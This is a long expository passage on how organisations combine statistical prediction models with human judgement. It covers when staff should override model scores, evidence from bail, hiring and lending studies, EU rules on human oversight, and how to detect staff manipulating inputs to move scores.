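Acting on a useful flag can erase the evidence that it is useful. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with a 10% risk, nurses flag 75, of whom 30 would deteriorate without treatment. Suppose the hospital sends a team to every flagged patient, and the team prevents 24 of those deteriorations. The records then show that 6 of the 75 flagged patients (8%) deteriorated, compared with 7.6% of the unflagged patients.

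A model retrained on these records will give flags almost no weight. It will put the next flagged patient's risk at about 8% instead of 40%. If the hospital relies on that score, it will stop sending the team, and the 24 deteriorations will return. Researchers call the general problem *performative prediction*, where predictions influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. Alur and colleagues say that their method for adding expert judgement doesn't extend to such cases.

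One response is to keep the flag's weight from a trial period in which flags did not summon anyone, and to refit only the rest of the model. This avoids the worst error, but the weight will gradually go out of date as staff and patients change. It may also be too small from the start, because a worried nurse will call a doctor even if the flag does not.

The hospital could instead count a patient as a true case if the team gave treatment the patient needed. If reviewers correctly identify the 24 rescued patients, the rate among flagged patients returns to 30 out of 75, or 40%. If they also count 10 patients who would have recovered anyway, the rate rises to 53%. Reviewers who don't know whether a nurse had flagged the patient are less likely to make that mistake.

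A third approach is to record each visit and treatment and estimate what would have happened without them. This requires some flagged patients who didn't get a visit but were otherwise similar to those who did. If the team visits every flagged patient, the records contain no such patients, and no statistical method can make up for their absence. For flagged patients with a low score, doctors might consider an immediate visit and a repeat check within half an hour equally acceptable. The hospital could then choose between the two at random, which would show how much immediate visits help and give later versions of the model a more accurate weight for the flag.

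## Deciding when people may still overrule the model

A model can use only the observations that somebody put on the form. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. In the version that became famous, someone then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would abandon the 90% estimate without needing a regression to tell them how much a broken leg matters. The form wouldn't include a question about broken legs, because too few cinema-goers have a broken leg for a regression to estimate its weight. Such rare, decisive facts are the strongest case for letting people override a model.

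Most reasons for doubting a prediction are much weaker than a broken leg. Suppose the formula gives a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema on each of 1,000 evenings. On 5 of them the professor has a broken leg and stays at home. On another 50 the professor looks tired, which lowers the chance to 75%. Someone who overrules the formula only for the broken leg gets 5 more predictions right than the formula does. Someone who also overrules it for tiredness loses about 25 correct predictions, because the professor still goes out on three-quarters of those evenings. That person ends up with about 20 fewer correct predictions than the formula. If the form had a box for tiredness, the formula would lower its estimate to 75% and still predict a trip to the cinema.

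In a 1989 article, Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. The 136 studies that Grove and Meehl summarise also suggest this. The human judges could have used any exceptional facts they noticed, but they were clearly more accurate than the formula in only 8 studies. Grove and Meehl think a combination of chance and the judges' extra information explains those 8 results.

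People also overrate what they know. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people checking facts with help from an AI system gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information and less because they distrusted the system. Feedback seldom corrects such overconfidence. For example, a loan officer never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

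### Giving the model the same weight every time

People who may override a model also have to decide how far to move its prediction. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong showed people an algorithm's predictions and asked them to predict demand for 20 products. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and to use the same weight whether or not they had valuable information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers call this *naïve advice-weighting*.

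The table shows why a constant weight fails. A planner tends to overestimate demand by 20 units, and in the second week also knows about a promotion that will add 40.

| | Actual demand | Algorithm | Planner alone | Average of the two | Algorithm plus the promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 100 | 100 | 120 | 110 | 100 |
| Promotion week | 140 | 100 | 160 | 130 | 140 |

In the ordinary week, the planner has no reason to move the forecast, but the average moves it by 10. In the promotion week, the average moves it by 30 when it should move by 40. The planner therefore departs too much from the algorithm when the private information is worthless and too little when it is valuable. In the experiment, this habit raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

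Both of the team's remedies reduced the error by helping people work out what the algorithm was missing. One listed the algorithm's inputs, and the other steered people to depart from the algorithm only because of private information. An organisation that keeps overrides can therefore improve them with a small change, by showing the model's inputs on the override screen. But the participants were predicting demand in an online task, and a judge or doctor may have habits that are harder to change.

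### Overrides in courts, hiring and lending

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

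Some of these overrides reflect a preference for releasing more or fewer people, which is a disagreement about policy, not risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that group with the 80% who had the lowest scores. To estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, the researchers used cases from judges who released nearly everyone with low scores. The court assigned cases almost at random, so those judges saw similar defendants.

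The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10%, who beat the algorithm, had about as much experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they also detained more low-risk defendants, but misconduct did not detectably fall. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race.

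The court could record some of what the better judges considered. These judges usually decided before the hearing, using a written report that included details the algorithm ignored, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness. The court could add those details as model inputs and measure how much they improve predictions, without asking anyone new questions. Reserving overrides for the best judges would be harder, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably.

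Hiring managers seem to have a similar problem. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, examined 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. According to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, managers were told whether each applicant fell into the top, middle or bottom group, but could still hire whom they liked. Testing increased the average hire's time in the job by about 15%. Among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to go against the test more often ended up with hires who left sooner. Time in the job is a narrow measure, since a manager might reasonably prefer a fast worker who leaves early. Even so, if managers made exceptions mainly because they knew something useful that the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have had hires who stayed longer.

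Discretion did better in an experiment with trade credit, in which a supplier lets a customer pay later. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company whose model recommends a credit limit for each customer. They randomly gave about half of 428 lenders a slider for raising or lowering the limit "to incorporate your expertise and private information". Over the next three months, lenders with the slider increased their departures from the model by 18% more than the others did. Their customers' payment behaviour and later credit scores also improved more.

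The reduction in credit risk came only from very opaque customers, private firms with neither public accounts nor social media. For private firms that used social media, the slider made no detectable difference, presumably because the model already had data about them. For customers that several suppliers were competing to serve, credit risk rose, but so did later sales. Those lenders may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. The model predicted only late payment, so that choice would look like a mistake if judged by credit risk alone.

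This experiment compared lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had less. Both groups could already depart somewhat from the model, within limits set by their employers, so the results don't show how the model would have performed without people. *Rise of the Machines*, an experiment in car lending, compared people and an algorithm more directly. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that loans underwritten by the algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults than those underwritten by people. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor reason to hand a loan to a person. Costello's lenders helped where the model had little data and the lenders had dealt with the customer themselves.

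*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a less favourable example of people working with a model, from a Chinese lender to small businesses. Loan officers met each applicant for about 30 minutes and then made the final decision. The AI system had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved. On average, the officers' decisions made less profit than the estimate for following the system, by about 0.5% of the amount lent, although they made more in 52% of cases. The officers did better when their written comments contained more soft information. They did worse when they had personal connections to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and in the half hour before dinner.

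Those findings exclude applicants whom the officers refused, and the profit from following the system is hypothetical. They still suggest that working conditions influence the quality of overrides. After the company began explicitly counting defaults in officers' evaluations in July 2024, soft information helped more and most of the conflicts of interest did less harm, but complexity and fatigue did more harm. How the lender presents the system may matter too. In a field experiment by Tian Lu, reported in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to question the AI system's recommendations.

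### Telling a habit from private knowledge

An organisation that already allows overrides can test whether they contain private information by trying to predict them from its recorded data. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers versus Machines*, did this with 37,449 credit ratings from a large American bank. A scorecard first rated each business borrower from 1 to 15, and a manager then set the final rating, more often raising the assessed risk than lowering it. Machine-learning models using the bank's recorded data reproduced the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy. Financial figures had the most influence on the predictions, and recorded judgements, such as those about the quality of the borrower's management, had less.

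If recorded data predict an adjustment, the manager's unrecorded knowledge cannot be the main reason for it. For example, if a manager habitually raises the estimated risk of every restaurant by two points, the bank can test whether the adjustment is justified. If restaurants default more often than the scorecard predicts, the bank should add a variable for the industry. Otherwise, it should stop making the adjustment.

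Suppose the manager raises one restaurant's rating by five points, and recorded data explain two of them. The other three might come from something the manager saw on a visit, or from a bad mood. To find out which, the bank can fit a regression that predicts default from the scorecard rating, the part of the adjustment that the data explain and the part they don't. If the unexplained part predicts default, managers know something that isn't in the data, and the bank should ask them what it is.

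Harding and Vasconcelos studied what managers did without judging whether it was right, because their data contained only 359 defaults and the bank often renegotiated loans before they failed. They also found differences between individual managers, which could reflect either different knowledge or different habits. Some overrides could be very valuable even when the models are accurate overall, because any broken-leg cases would be among the few ratings that the models got wrong.

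The bail study did include outcomes. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict judges' release decisions from the recorded data, much as Goldberg had modelled his psychologists. The better judges outperformed this model, which suggests they used relevant information missing from the recorded data. The weaker judges did worse than the model, so whatever they added to the recorded data was mostly noise.

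### Overrides with conditions

An organisation can allow overrides but require a reason for each one, chosen from a short list that includes "other". Suppose a bank's officers lower the estimated risk of 200 borrowers because of a new contract that isn't yet in the accounts, and of another 200 because the owner seems trustworthy. The model predicted 20 defaults in each group. If 8 borrowers in the first group and 21 in the second default, the bank should add a question about new contracts to the form and stop accepting apparent trustworthiness as a reason for an override.

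The bank should then ask every borrower about new contracts and refit the weight. Officers had mentioned contracts only when they thought them important enough to change the decision, so the effect among those 200 borrowers may be larger than the effect of new contracts in general. Recurring reasons then become structured inputs, and officers override the model only for facts still too rare to have a box.

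Such a list could start with the comments at the Chinese lender. Chen and colleagues coded whether officers mentioned the borrower's supply chain, support from family, an explanation for a lawsuit, or a recommendation from an existing client or acquaintance. The wording of a list can also push decisions in one direction. In the bail system, pretrial officers could note aggravating factors and, with a supervisor's approval, propose an override. They proposed overrides in about 8% of cases, nearly always for detention. A court that wants to hear about exceptions in both directions should also list reasons for release.

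A second option is to limit the size of overrides. Some employers in the trade-credit experiment made lenders follow the model strictly, while others allowed limited departures without approval from senior managers. A limit reduces the damage from a bad override, but it also prevents large corrections when they are needed. If staff can change an estimate by at most 10 percentage points, the professor with a broken leg still has an 80% chance of going to the cinema. A limit can also allow the wrong overrides, since large adjustments to company forecasts tended to improve them and small ones tended to make them worse. It may be better to discourage small changes and send large ones to a second person for quick approval.

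A third option is to limit the number. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, analyse a caseworker who has a fixed budget of overrides. In each period, two homeless households need one place in transitional housing. The rule gives it to the household in greater need, but the caseworker can spend an override to give it to the other if that household would benefit more. The best policy is to override only when the gain is at least

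V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

where τ is the number of periods left, including this one, k is the number of overrides left, and V is the total benefit the caseworker can expect from then on. The difference is what the override would be worth if the caseworker saved it.

Suppose the caseworker has one override and three weeks left. Each week there is a 50% chance that an override would gain nothing, a 25% chance that it would gain 5 extra months of stable housing, and a 25% chance that it would gain 11. In the last week, an unused override is worth 4 months on average, so in the second week the caseworker should use it for a gain of either 5 or 11. The override is therefore worth 6 months on average at the start of the second week, so in the first week the caseworker should pass up a gain of 5.

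Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for many common distributions, the best rate of overriding depends only on the shape of the distribution of gains. If every gain were twice as large, the thresholds would double too, and the caseworker would override just as often. The caseworker does better to save overrides for the rare case when most gains are modest and a few are enormous, as with broken legs, and to use them early when gains are all similar.

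The paper also examines records from homeless services in St. Louis. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when recent departures had freed places in it, which fits the paper's model. They also overrode more often on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, but staffing and the timing of applications could explain that. The researchers used decision trees to infer the baseline rule from the records, so the data describe departures from an estimated rule. The caseworkers had no override budget, so the data can't show whether one would improve decisions.

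A budget for overrides works only if people can tell their best reasons from their merely good ones, and the evidence on bail judges suggests that many can't. A budget is also dangerous where a single missed case can be fatal. A nurse who has used up the month's calls must still be able to summon the team for a patient who looks wrong.

The organisation could instead limit which cases people may override. Agarwal and colleagues find that the best policy in their setting is to automate the cases where the AI system is confident and give people the rest, together with its prediction. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing beyond the benefit of dividing the cases this way. But the model's confidence reflects only the data it has. The formula was 90% sure about the professor, so a rule that automated every prediction above 85% would have prevented the override in that famous case.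 A sensible compromise is to automate confident cases by default but let staff reopen one by naming a specific fact that the model lacks.

### Reasons to keep an override that do not concern accuracy

Even if a model would be more accurate alone, an organisation may want a person to answer for its decisions. But letting that person override the model doesn't guarantee accountability, because a recommendation can also shield them from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases with and without algorithmic recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, which is consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistaken lenient decision when the algorithm had recommended leniency.

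More public scrutiny may not help much. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They soon returned to their usual behavior, and misconduct hardly changed.

People affected by a decision also need a way to contest it. If a borrower's file contains someone else's unpaid debt, the bank can correct the file and run the model again without overriding it. But a borrower who missed payments while in hospital may have an accurate file and a good explanation that the form has no field for. Only someone with the power to change the result can take the explanation into account.

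Staff are also more willing to use a model if they have some control over it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were much more likely to choose an imperfect algorithm's forecasts when they could adjust them, and that the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. This supports allowing small adjustments even if they don't improve the forecasts. The freedom that makes people accept a rule can also make its predictions worse, which Neumann and colleagues, who study hiring and admissions, call the autonomy-validity dilemma. Structured inputs also give staff some control, because they can see their own observations change the score. If the organisation bans overrides altogether, staff may change those inputs to get the result they want.

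Customers can have similar preferences. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested investment advice with clients of a large European savings bank. Clients were more likely to follow the advice when a human adviser had the final say than when it came from the AI system alone.

The law may require that people be able to overrule the model, however accurate it is. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the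 score. Having an employee approve every score without question is therefore a weak defence against a claim that the decision was automated.

The EU's AI Act classes many systems used in hiring and credit scoring as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can, as appropriate and proportionate, "disregard, override or reverse" an output in any particular situation. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so an organisation needs to check the Act as amended for the date that applies to its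 system.

Article 14 is compatible with requiring a reason for an override, or a second person's quick approval for a large change. A strict override budget is harder to reconcile with it, because an overseer who has used the last override cannot reverse the output in the next case. An organisation could instead let staff exceed the budget but require them to discuss their reasons with a colleague afterwards.

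## Recognising reports changed to move the score

A bank that stops its loan officers from overriding a model still relies on them to enter the facts, so an officer who wants a different decision can change an entry instead. This is *strategic reporting*, which means changing a report to obtain a preferred score or decision rather than because the observation changed. It affects the case just as an override would, but the officer gives no reason for it, and the false entry goes into the data the bank later uses to refit the model.

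### Re-entering figures until the loan passes

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied consumer loans at a major European bank where officers could not override the rating system. An officer entered a customer's details, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). It automatically rejected any application rated worse than a cut-off, but the officer could change an entry and request a new rating.

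Officers could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, based on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. Getting an application accepted was worth about 20 times as much to an officer as improving its rating by one notch.

Between May 2008 and June 2010, 5,634 officers handled 242,011 applications and requested 442,255 ratings. The bank's official systems kept only the last rating for each application. One risk-management system stored every rating, but most officers didn't know this.

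In one case from May 2009, a customer wanted to borrow €4,000. The officer entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900, and the system gave a rating of 12, which missed the cut-off of 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced an 11. The officer then rejected the loan manually and changed the debts to €19,000, but the application failed again. The officer put the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

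Few cases are this blatant, and officers also re-enter figures to correct honest mistakes. On 1 January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the officers' lending targets unchanged, which helps to distinguish manipulation from correction. The table shows how many ratings officers requested per application on either side of the cut-off.

| Period | First rating just good enough | First rating just too poor |
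|---|---|---|
| 2008, cut-off 14 | 2.09 | 3.23 |
| 2009 onwards, cut-off 11 | 1.93 | 2.76 |

Typing errors are unlikely to follow the cut-off when it moves. But an honest officer might check a rejected application more carefully than an accepted one, which would produce the same jump. Default rates are a better test. If officers were correcting mistakes, the customers whose details they re-entered would default about as often as other customers with the same final rating, but at the cut-off they defaulted more often.

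| Final rating | Defaulted within a year, one or two ratings requested | Defaulted within a year, more than two requested |
|---|---|---|
| 14, in 2008 | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| 11, from 2009 | 7.8% | 10.1% |

Among loans two notches better than the cut-off, where officers had little to gain from changing the figures, the difference was about half a percentage point in 2008 and disappeared from 2009 onward. Across all loans, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of ratings was associated with a 12% to 16% higher default rate.

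Berg and colleagues also used the first rating and the change between the first and last ratings to predict default. Only the first rating was informative. This is hard to reconcile with honest editing, which should make the last rating more accurate.

The officers seem to have chosen entries that were hard to check. Default was more common when they had reduced a customer's recorded debts or costs, which they could do by leaving something out, whereas adding income or assets would have required documents. Default was also more common when little time had passed between ratings, which suggests that officers were trying out numbers without going back to the customer's papers.

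In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, the published version of the study, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimate that the officers' incentives lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Officers with low sales manipulated ratings more near the end of the year.

These officers were entering facts that a lender could check against a payslip or bank statement. Subjective items, such as a rating of how well a borrower runs the business, can't be checked against a document, so they may be easier to manipulate.

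### Moving from overrides to answers

Six Swiss banks let their loan officers both enter their judgments into a rating model and override its result. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) examined 10,568 ratings that 580 of these officers proposed for small businesses in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*. A formula scored each firm's accounts and payment history. The officer then answered seven questions about the firm's management and prospects on a scale from below average to above average. The system combined the score and the answers into a rating from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). An officer who disagreed could override the rating but had to explain why in a report.

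Loan officers' pay depended on how much the bank lent, either directly or through their appraisals. About 77% of the ratings needed approval from a credit officer, whose pay and career did not depend on lending. Loan officers proposed ratings about 0.2 notches higher on average when approval was needed, equivalent to adding one notch for one client in five, as if they expected a tougher reviewer.

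The reviewers reversed about one in six overrides but rarely corrected for generous answers to the seven questions. More experienced officers seem to have taken advantage of this. The table shows how much higher the ratings were when they needed approval.

| Officer's experience with the rating system | Increase through the seven answers | Increase through overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Below the median | 0.05 notches | 0.16 notches |
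| Above the median | 0.13 notches | 0.07 notches |

The last figure is not statistically different from zero. So experienced officers got much of their increase from the structured inputs, while newer officers relied mainly on the override. A bank that judged discretion by counting overrides would conclude that experienced officers interfered less, although the total increase was about the same for both groups.

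The evidence that needing approval caused the inflation is weaker than the evidence from the European bank. Some of the Swiss banks required approval for nearly every rating and others for almost none, so other differences between the banks could be responsible. One bank had a good mix of both, and its gap was 0.16 notches. That gap fell to 0.09 and was no longer statistically clear once Brown and colleagues allowed for the officers' experience and gender.

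The inflated ratings were still informative. For two of the banks, the researchers could match 3,889 ratings with 161 defaults. Firms were less likely to default if officers had rated them more favourably than the firms' accounts justified, and this held about equally whether or not the rating needed approval. The reviewers' corrections had no detectable relationship with default. Officers may have inflated ratings only for firms that deserved it.

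However, most of the defaults were among firms with weak accounts. For the weakest firms, the seven answers had no effect on the rating, so officers could raise it only with an override. The result is therefore better evidence about overrides with a written reason than about the answers that experienced officers preferred to change.

### When ratings stop predicting

Paying loan officers by volume can also make a rating useless even if nobody inflates it. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) describes a pilot in the small-business unit of a large American bank. In January 2005 the bank cut the fixed salaries of about half its New England loan officers by 20% and added a bonus. Half of the bonus formula was based on the amount they lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on the speed of decisions. The other officers stayed on fixed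 salaries. An officer's group depended on which of two old computer systems handled the branch's personnel records, and the two groups' loans had looked alike the year before.

Officers on the new pay made 31% more loans, and their loans were 15% larger. The default rate on those loans was 5.2%, 24% higher than the 4.2% for officers on fixed salaries. The bank ended the pilot early in 2006.

Each officer also rated applicants' risk from 1 to 10, based partly on an interview. These ratings helped predict which loans would default when officers were on fixed salaries, but had no detectable relationship with default when officers were on volume pay. A default model the researchers had fitted to the bank's 2004 loans also stopped working for the volume-pay group.

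The evidence doesn't show that the officers falsified their ratings. The average rating of approved loans did not change, whereas officers trying to get loans through would have improved it. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers ignored unfavourable soft information. Since the bonus rewarded speed, the officers may also have put less care into the ratings.

The model still predicted defaults on loans of normal size, but not on unusually large ones. Officers on volume pay approved more than the customer had asked for in 17.4% of their loans, compared with about 3.5% for other officers, and the 2004 data contained few such loans to learn from. An organisation whose model fails after a change in pay should therefore check whether the cases have changed before it accuses anyone of lying.

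### Poverty scores in Colombia

People can also change reports for political gain. In the 1990s Colombia began scoring poor households from 0 (poorest) to 100, using answers about their housing, utilities, education, income and family members. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and software, but municipalities interviewed the households and processed the answers.

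At first, local officials didn't know how the software calculated the score. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to them in a presentation and a pamphlet. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that a sharp drop appeared exactly at the eligibility threshold at about that time. Many people scored just low enough to qualify, and far fewer scored just above the threshold. The drop was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive.

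In an earlier version of the paper, Camacho and Conover (2010) looked for the source of the manipulation in records covering about 18 million people. They first recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched the recorded scores, so officials had generally not typed a false score over the real one. But the recalculated scores showed the same drop at 47, so the answers must have been wrong.

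A search for families in the same municipality and month with almost identical answers found about 415,000 people with highly suspicious records, of whom 97% had scores below 47. In a national household survey from 1993, about half of respondents would have scored that low. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31 and gave the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. The same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker appeared on all the records.

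Camacho and Conover found no drop at 47 in household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, where respondents had nothing to gain from a low score. This suggests that the growing number of low scores wasn't simply due to the country becoming poorer. The balance of interviews between poorer and richer neighbourhoods also stayed about the same, which suggests that officials hadn't just got better at finding poor families.

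We can't tell from the bunching who changed a particular answer. There were stories of families hiding possessions, and even borrowing one another's children for the interview. Interviewers could also have helped families they felt sorry for. The 45,000 identical records suggest that someone in an office was responsible for those, but a family with a score of 46 could have got it in any of these ways, or because it was poor.

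### Filling in the form after the decision

Social workers can use a form to justify a decision they have already made. Queensland introduced structured tools to make child protection decisions more consistent. Gillingham and Humphreys (2010), in *Child Protection Practitioners and Decision-Making Tools*, reported that practitioners there often completed the tools after deciding what to do, and that some adjusted their answers to get the result they wanted.

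Changing reports to move the score makes the tool look more accurate and more widely accepted than it is. Suppose a worker decides to close a case and then answers the questions so that the tool recommends closing it. The records will show that the worker and the tool agreed, with no override. If the decision was right, the tool will get credit for the worker's prediction.

### Changes by officers and changes by the agency

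Analysts also need to distinguish false reports from changes to the model. The two are easily confused. For example, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced a risk tool nationally in 2013, and researchers have described its whole history as manipulation. The tool used database records and an interview to rate a person's risk of absconding and risk to public safety as low, medium or high. At first it could recommend release, detention with the option of bond, or detention without bond, or it could leave the choice to a supervisor, who made the final decision in every case.

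Supervisors openly overrode the tool to detain people whom it recommended releasing. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, found in records from the New York area that the rate of these overrides for people with a low risk to public safety rose from about 15% to almost 40% between February and May 2017.

The agency separately changed what the tool could recommend. In February 2015, under President Obama, it removed the option of bond. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, it removed the release option on 5 June 2017, under President Trump, leaving the tool able to recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor. The override rate then fell quickly, because supervisors who wanted to detain somebody no longer had release recommendations to override.

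The agency changed the points as well. Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, report that from February 2015, entering the country without authorisation after the start of 2014 earned 14 points for flight risk, and 9 points were enough for a "high" rating. Living with close family, having a spouse or child who was a US citizen, a stable address, military service and property could each take off one point. Someone with every possible deduction would still have had 9 points, so an officer could record all these ties accurately without changing the "high" rating.

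*Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) reports that ICE altered scores and thresholds partly to reduce how often supervisors overrode the tool. An organisation can lower its override rate by changing its model to match what staff already do, so a falling rate is not evidence that the model's predictions have become more accurate.

Neither the overrides nor the new weights count as strategic reporting, and an audit comparing officers' entries with the underlying documents could have found every entry correct. One item in the tool did depend heavily on what officers noticed. They had to record whether a person had a "special vulnerability", such as pregnancy or a serious mental illness. Officers recorded one for only 6% of people, which Koulish and Evans consider too low. Officers may have deliberately left vulnerabilities out, but rushed interviews or people's reluctance to disclose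 abuse could also explain the low figure.

### Why people change their reports

Pay is the easiest motive to study, because a bank can change a bonus and researchers can observe the effect. Loyalty may work more subtly. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard risk instruments. The researchers led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores than the defence group, and the difference was greater on the instrument that required more judgement.

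The experts may have been honest. Someone who expects to help the defence may sincerely read an ambiguous remark in a file as remorse. This is not strategic reporting under a strict definition, because the expert's observation really has changed. But it does similar damage to the model, and asking the experts whether they had been truthful would not reveal it. Murrie and colleagues randomly assigned which side the experts believed had hired them, so the result is strong evidence of bias rather than just ordinary disagreement between raters.

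A caseworker may change an answer to protect a client. If a homeless man needs one more point to qualify for a flat, the caseworker might record a night in hospital that never happened. The man then gets the flat instead of another applicant whose caseworker reported truthfully.

Staff can also change reports to protect themselves. A police officer who grades every domestic abuse case as high risk will never have to explain why a victim who was later attacked had a low grade. Unlike a sales bonus, which pushes scores towards the result that earns staff money, this motive pushes scores towards the error they are less likely to be blamed for.

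People may even change what they do to influence a future model. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman and colleagues (2024) had people play a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. People who were told their choices would train an AI system rejected more unfair offers, even though this cost them money. A nurse who knows that their answers will be used to set the model's weights next year might similarly report what they think the model should learn instead of what happened on the ward. The experiment concerned fairness in a game, so it shows only that such an effect is possible.

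The most sympathetic motive is to correct a score that seems wrong. Suppose a patient's daughter tells the nurse that her father isn't himself, and the form has no box for this. The model puts his risk of deteriorating at 5%, but about 20% of patients like him deteriorate. The nurse falsely ticks "mottled skin", and the model's estimate rises to 30%. The estimate was 15 percentage points too low and is now 10 points too high, so the false tick has made it more accurate. If the ward sends a doctor to anyone above 20%, the tick has also got the patient seen.

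If a nurse ticks the same box to protect herself when the patient's risk really is 5%, a correct estimate becomes 25 points too high. The two false ticks look the same in the records, and both harm later patients once the hospital refits the model. The table assumes that nurses correctly tick the box for 100 patients with mottled skin, 30 of whom deteriorate, and falsely tick it for another 100.

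| Reason for the false ticks | Falsely ticked patients who deteriorate | Risk the model learns for a tick |
|---|---|---|
| No false ticks | none | 30% |
| Correcting a score that is too low | 20 of 100 | 25% |
| Self-protection | 5 of 100 | 17.5% |

In the last row, a patient who really has mottled skin falls below the ward's 20% threshold and doesn't get a doctor. Nurses who notice this may start adding a second false tick. Even well-meant corrections make the item less useful, because the model attributes the daughter's warning to the patient's skin.

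### Signs to look for

An organisation seldom knows what its staff observed, so it usually has to infer from patterns in their reports whether they changed them to move the score. Each of these patterns also has innocent explanations.

| Sign | Useful comparison | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scores bunch on the favourable side of a cut-off | Similar people's scores where nothing depends on them | Staff recheck near misses |
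| Staff edit entries repeatedly until the score passes | Whether the first or last entry predicts the outcome better | Staff are correcting mistakes |
| Answers shift after staff learn the weights | Items that staff cannot change | Staff received training at the same time |
| An item's link with the outcome weakens | Staff who have different incentives | The mix of cases has changed, or staff prevented the outcome |
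| Many cases have nearly identical answers | Other offices and interviewers | The cases really are similar |

Bunching can give a rough estimate of how many scores have been moved. Suppose a housing service gives priority to anyone with at least 60 points. Of 1,000 assessments, 60 have scores from 57 to 59 and 90 have scores from 60 to 62. If scores were normally spread evenly over this range, each group would contain 75 people, so caseworkers may have raised about 15 people's scores to 60 or above. This method works only for small changes near the cut-off, so it would miss an applicant whose score a caseworker raised from 40 to 70, just as it would have missed the 45,000 Colombians with a score of 31.

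Bunching also requires staff to know roughly where the cut-off is. If they know only that a worse answer brings help sooner, they may exaggerate every answer a little, and the distribution of scores will shift without a visible jump. Comparing these answers with answers from a period or place where reporting had no consequences could still reveal the shift.

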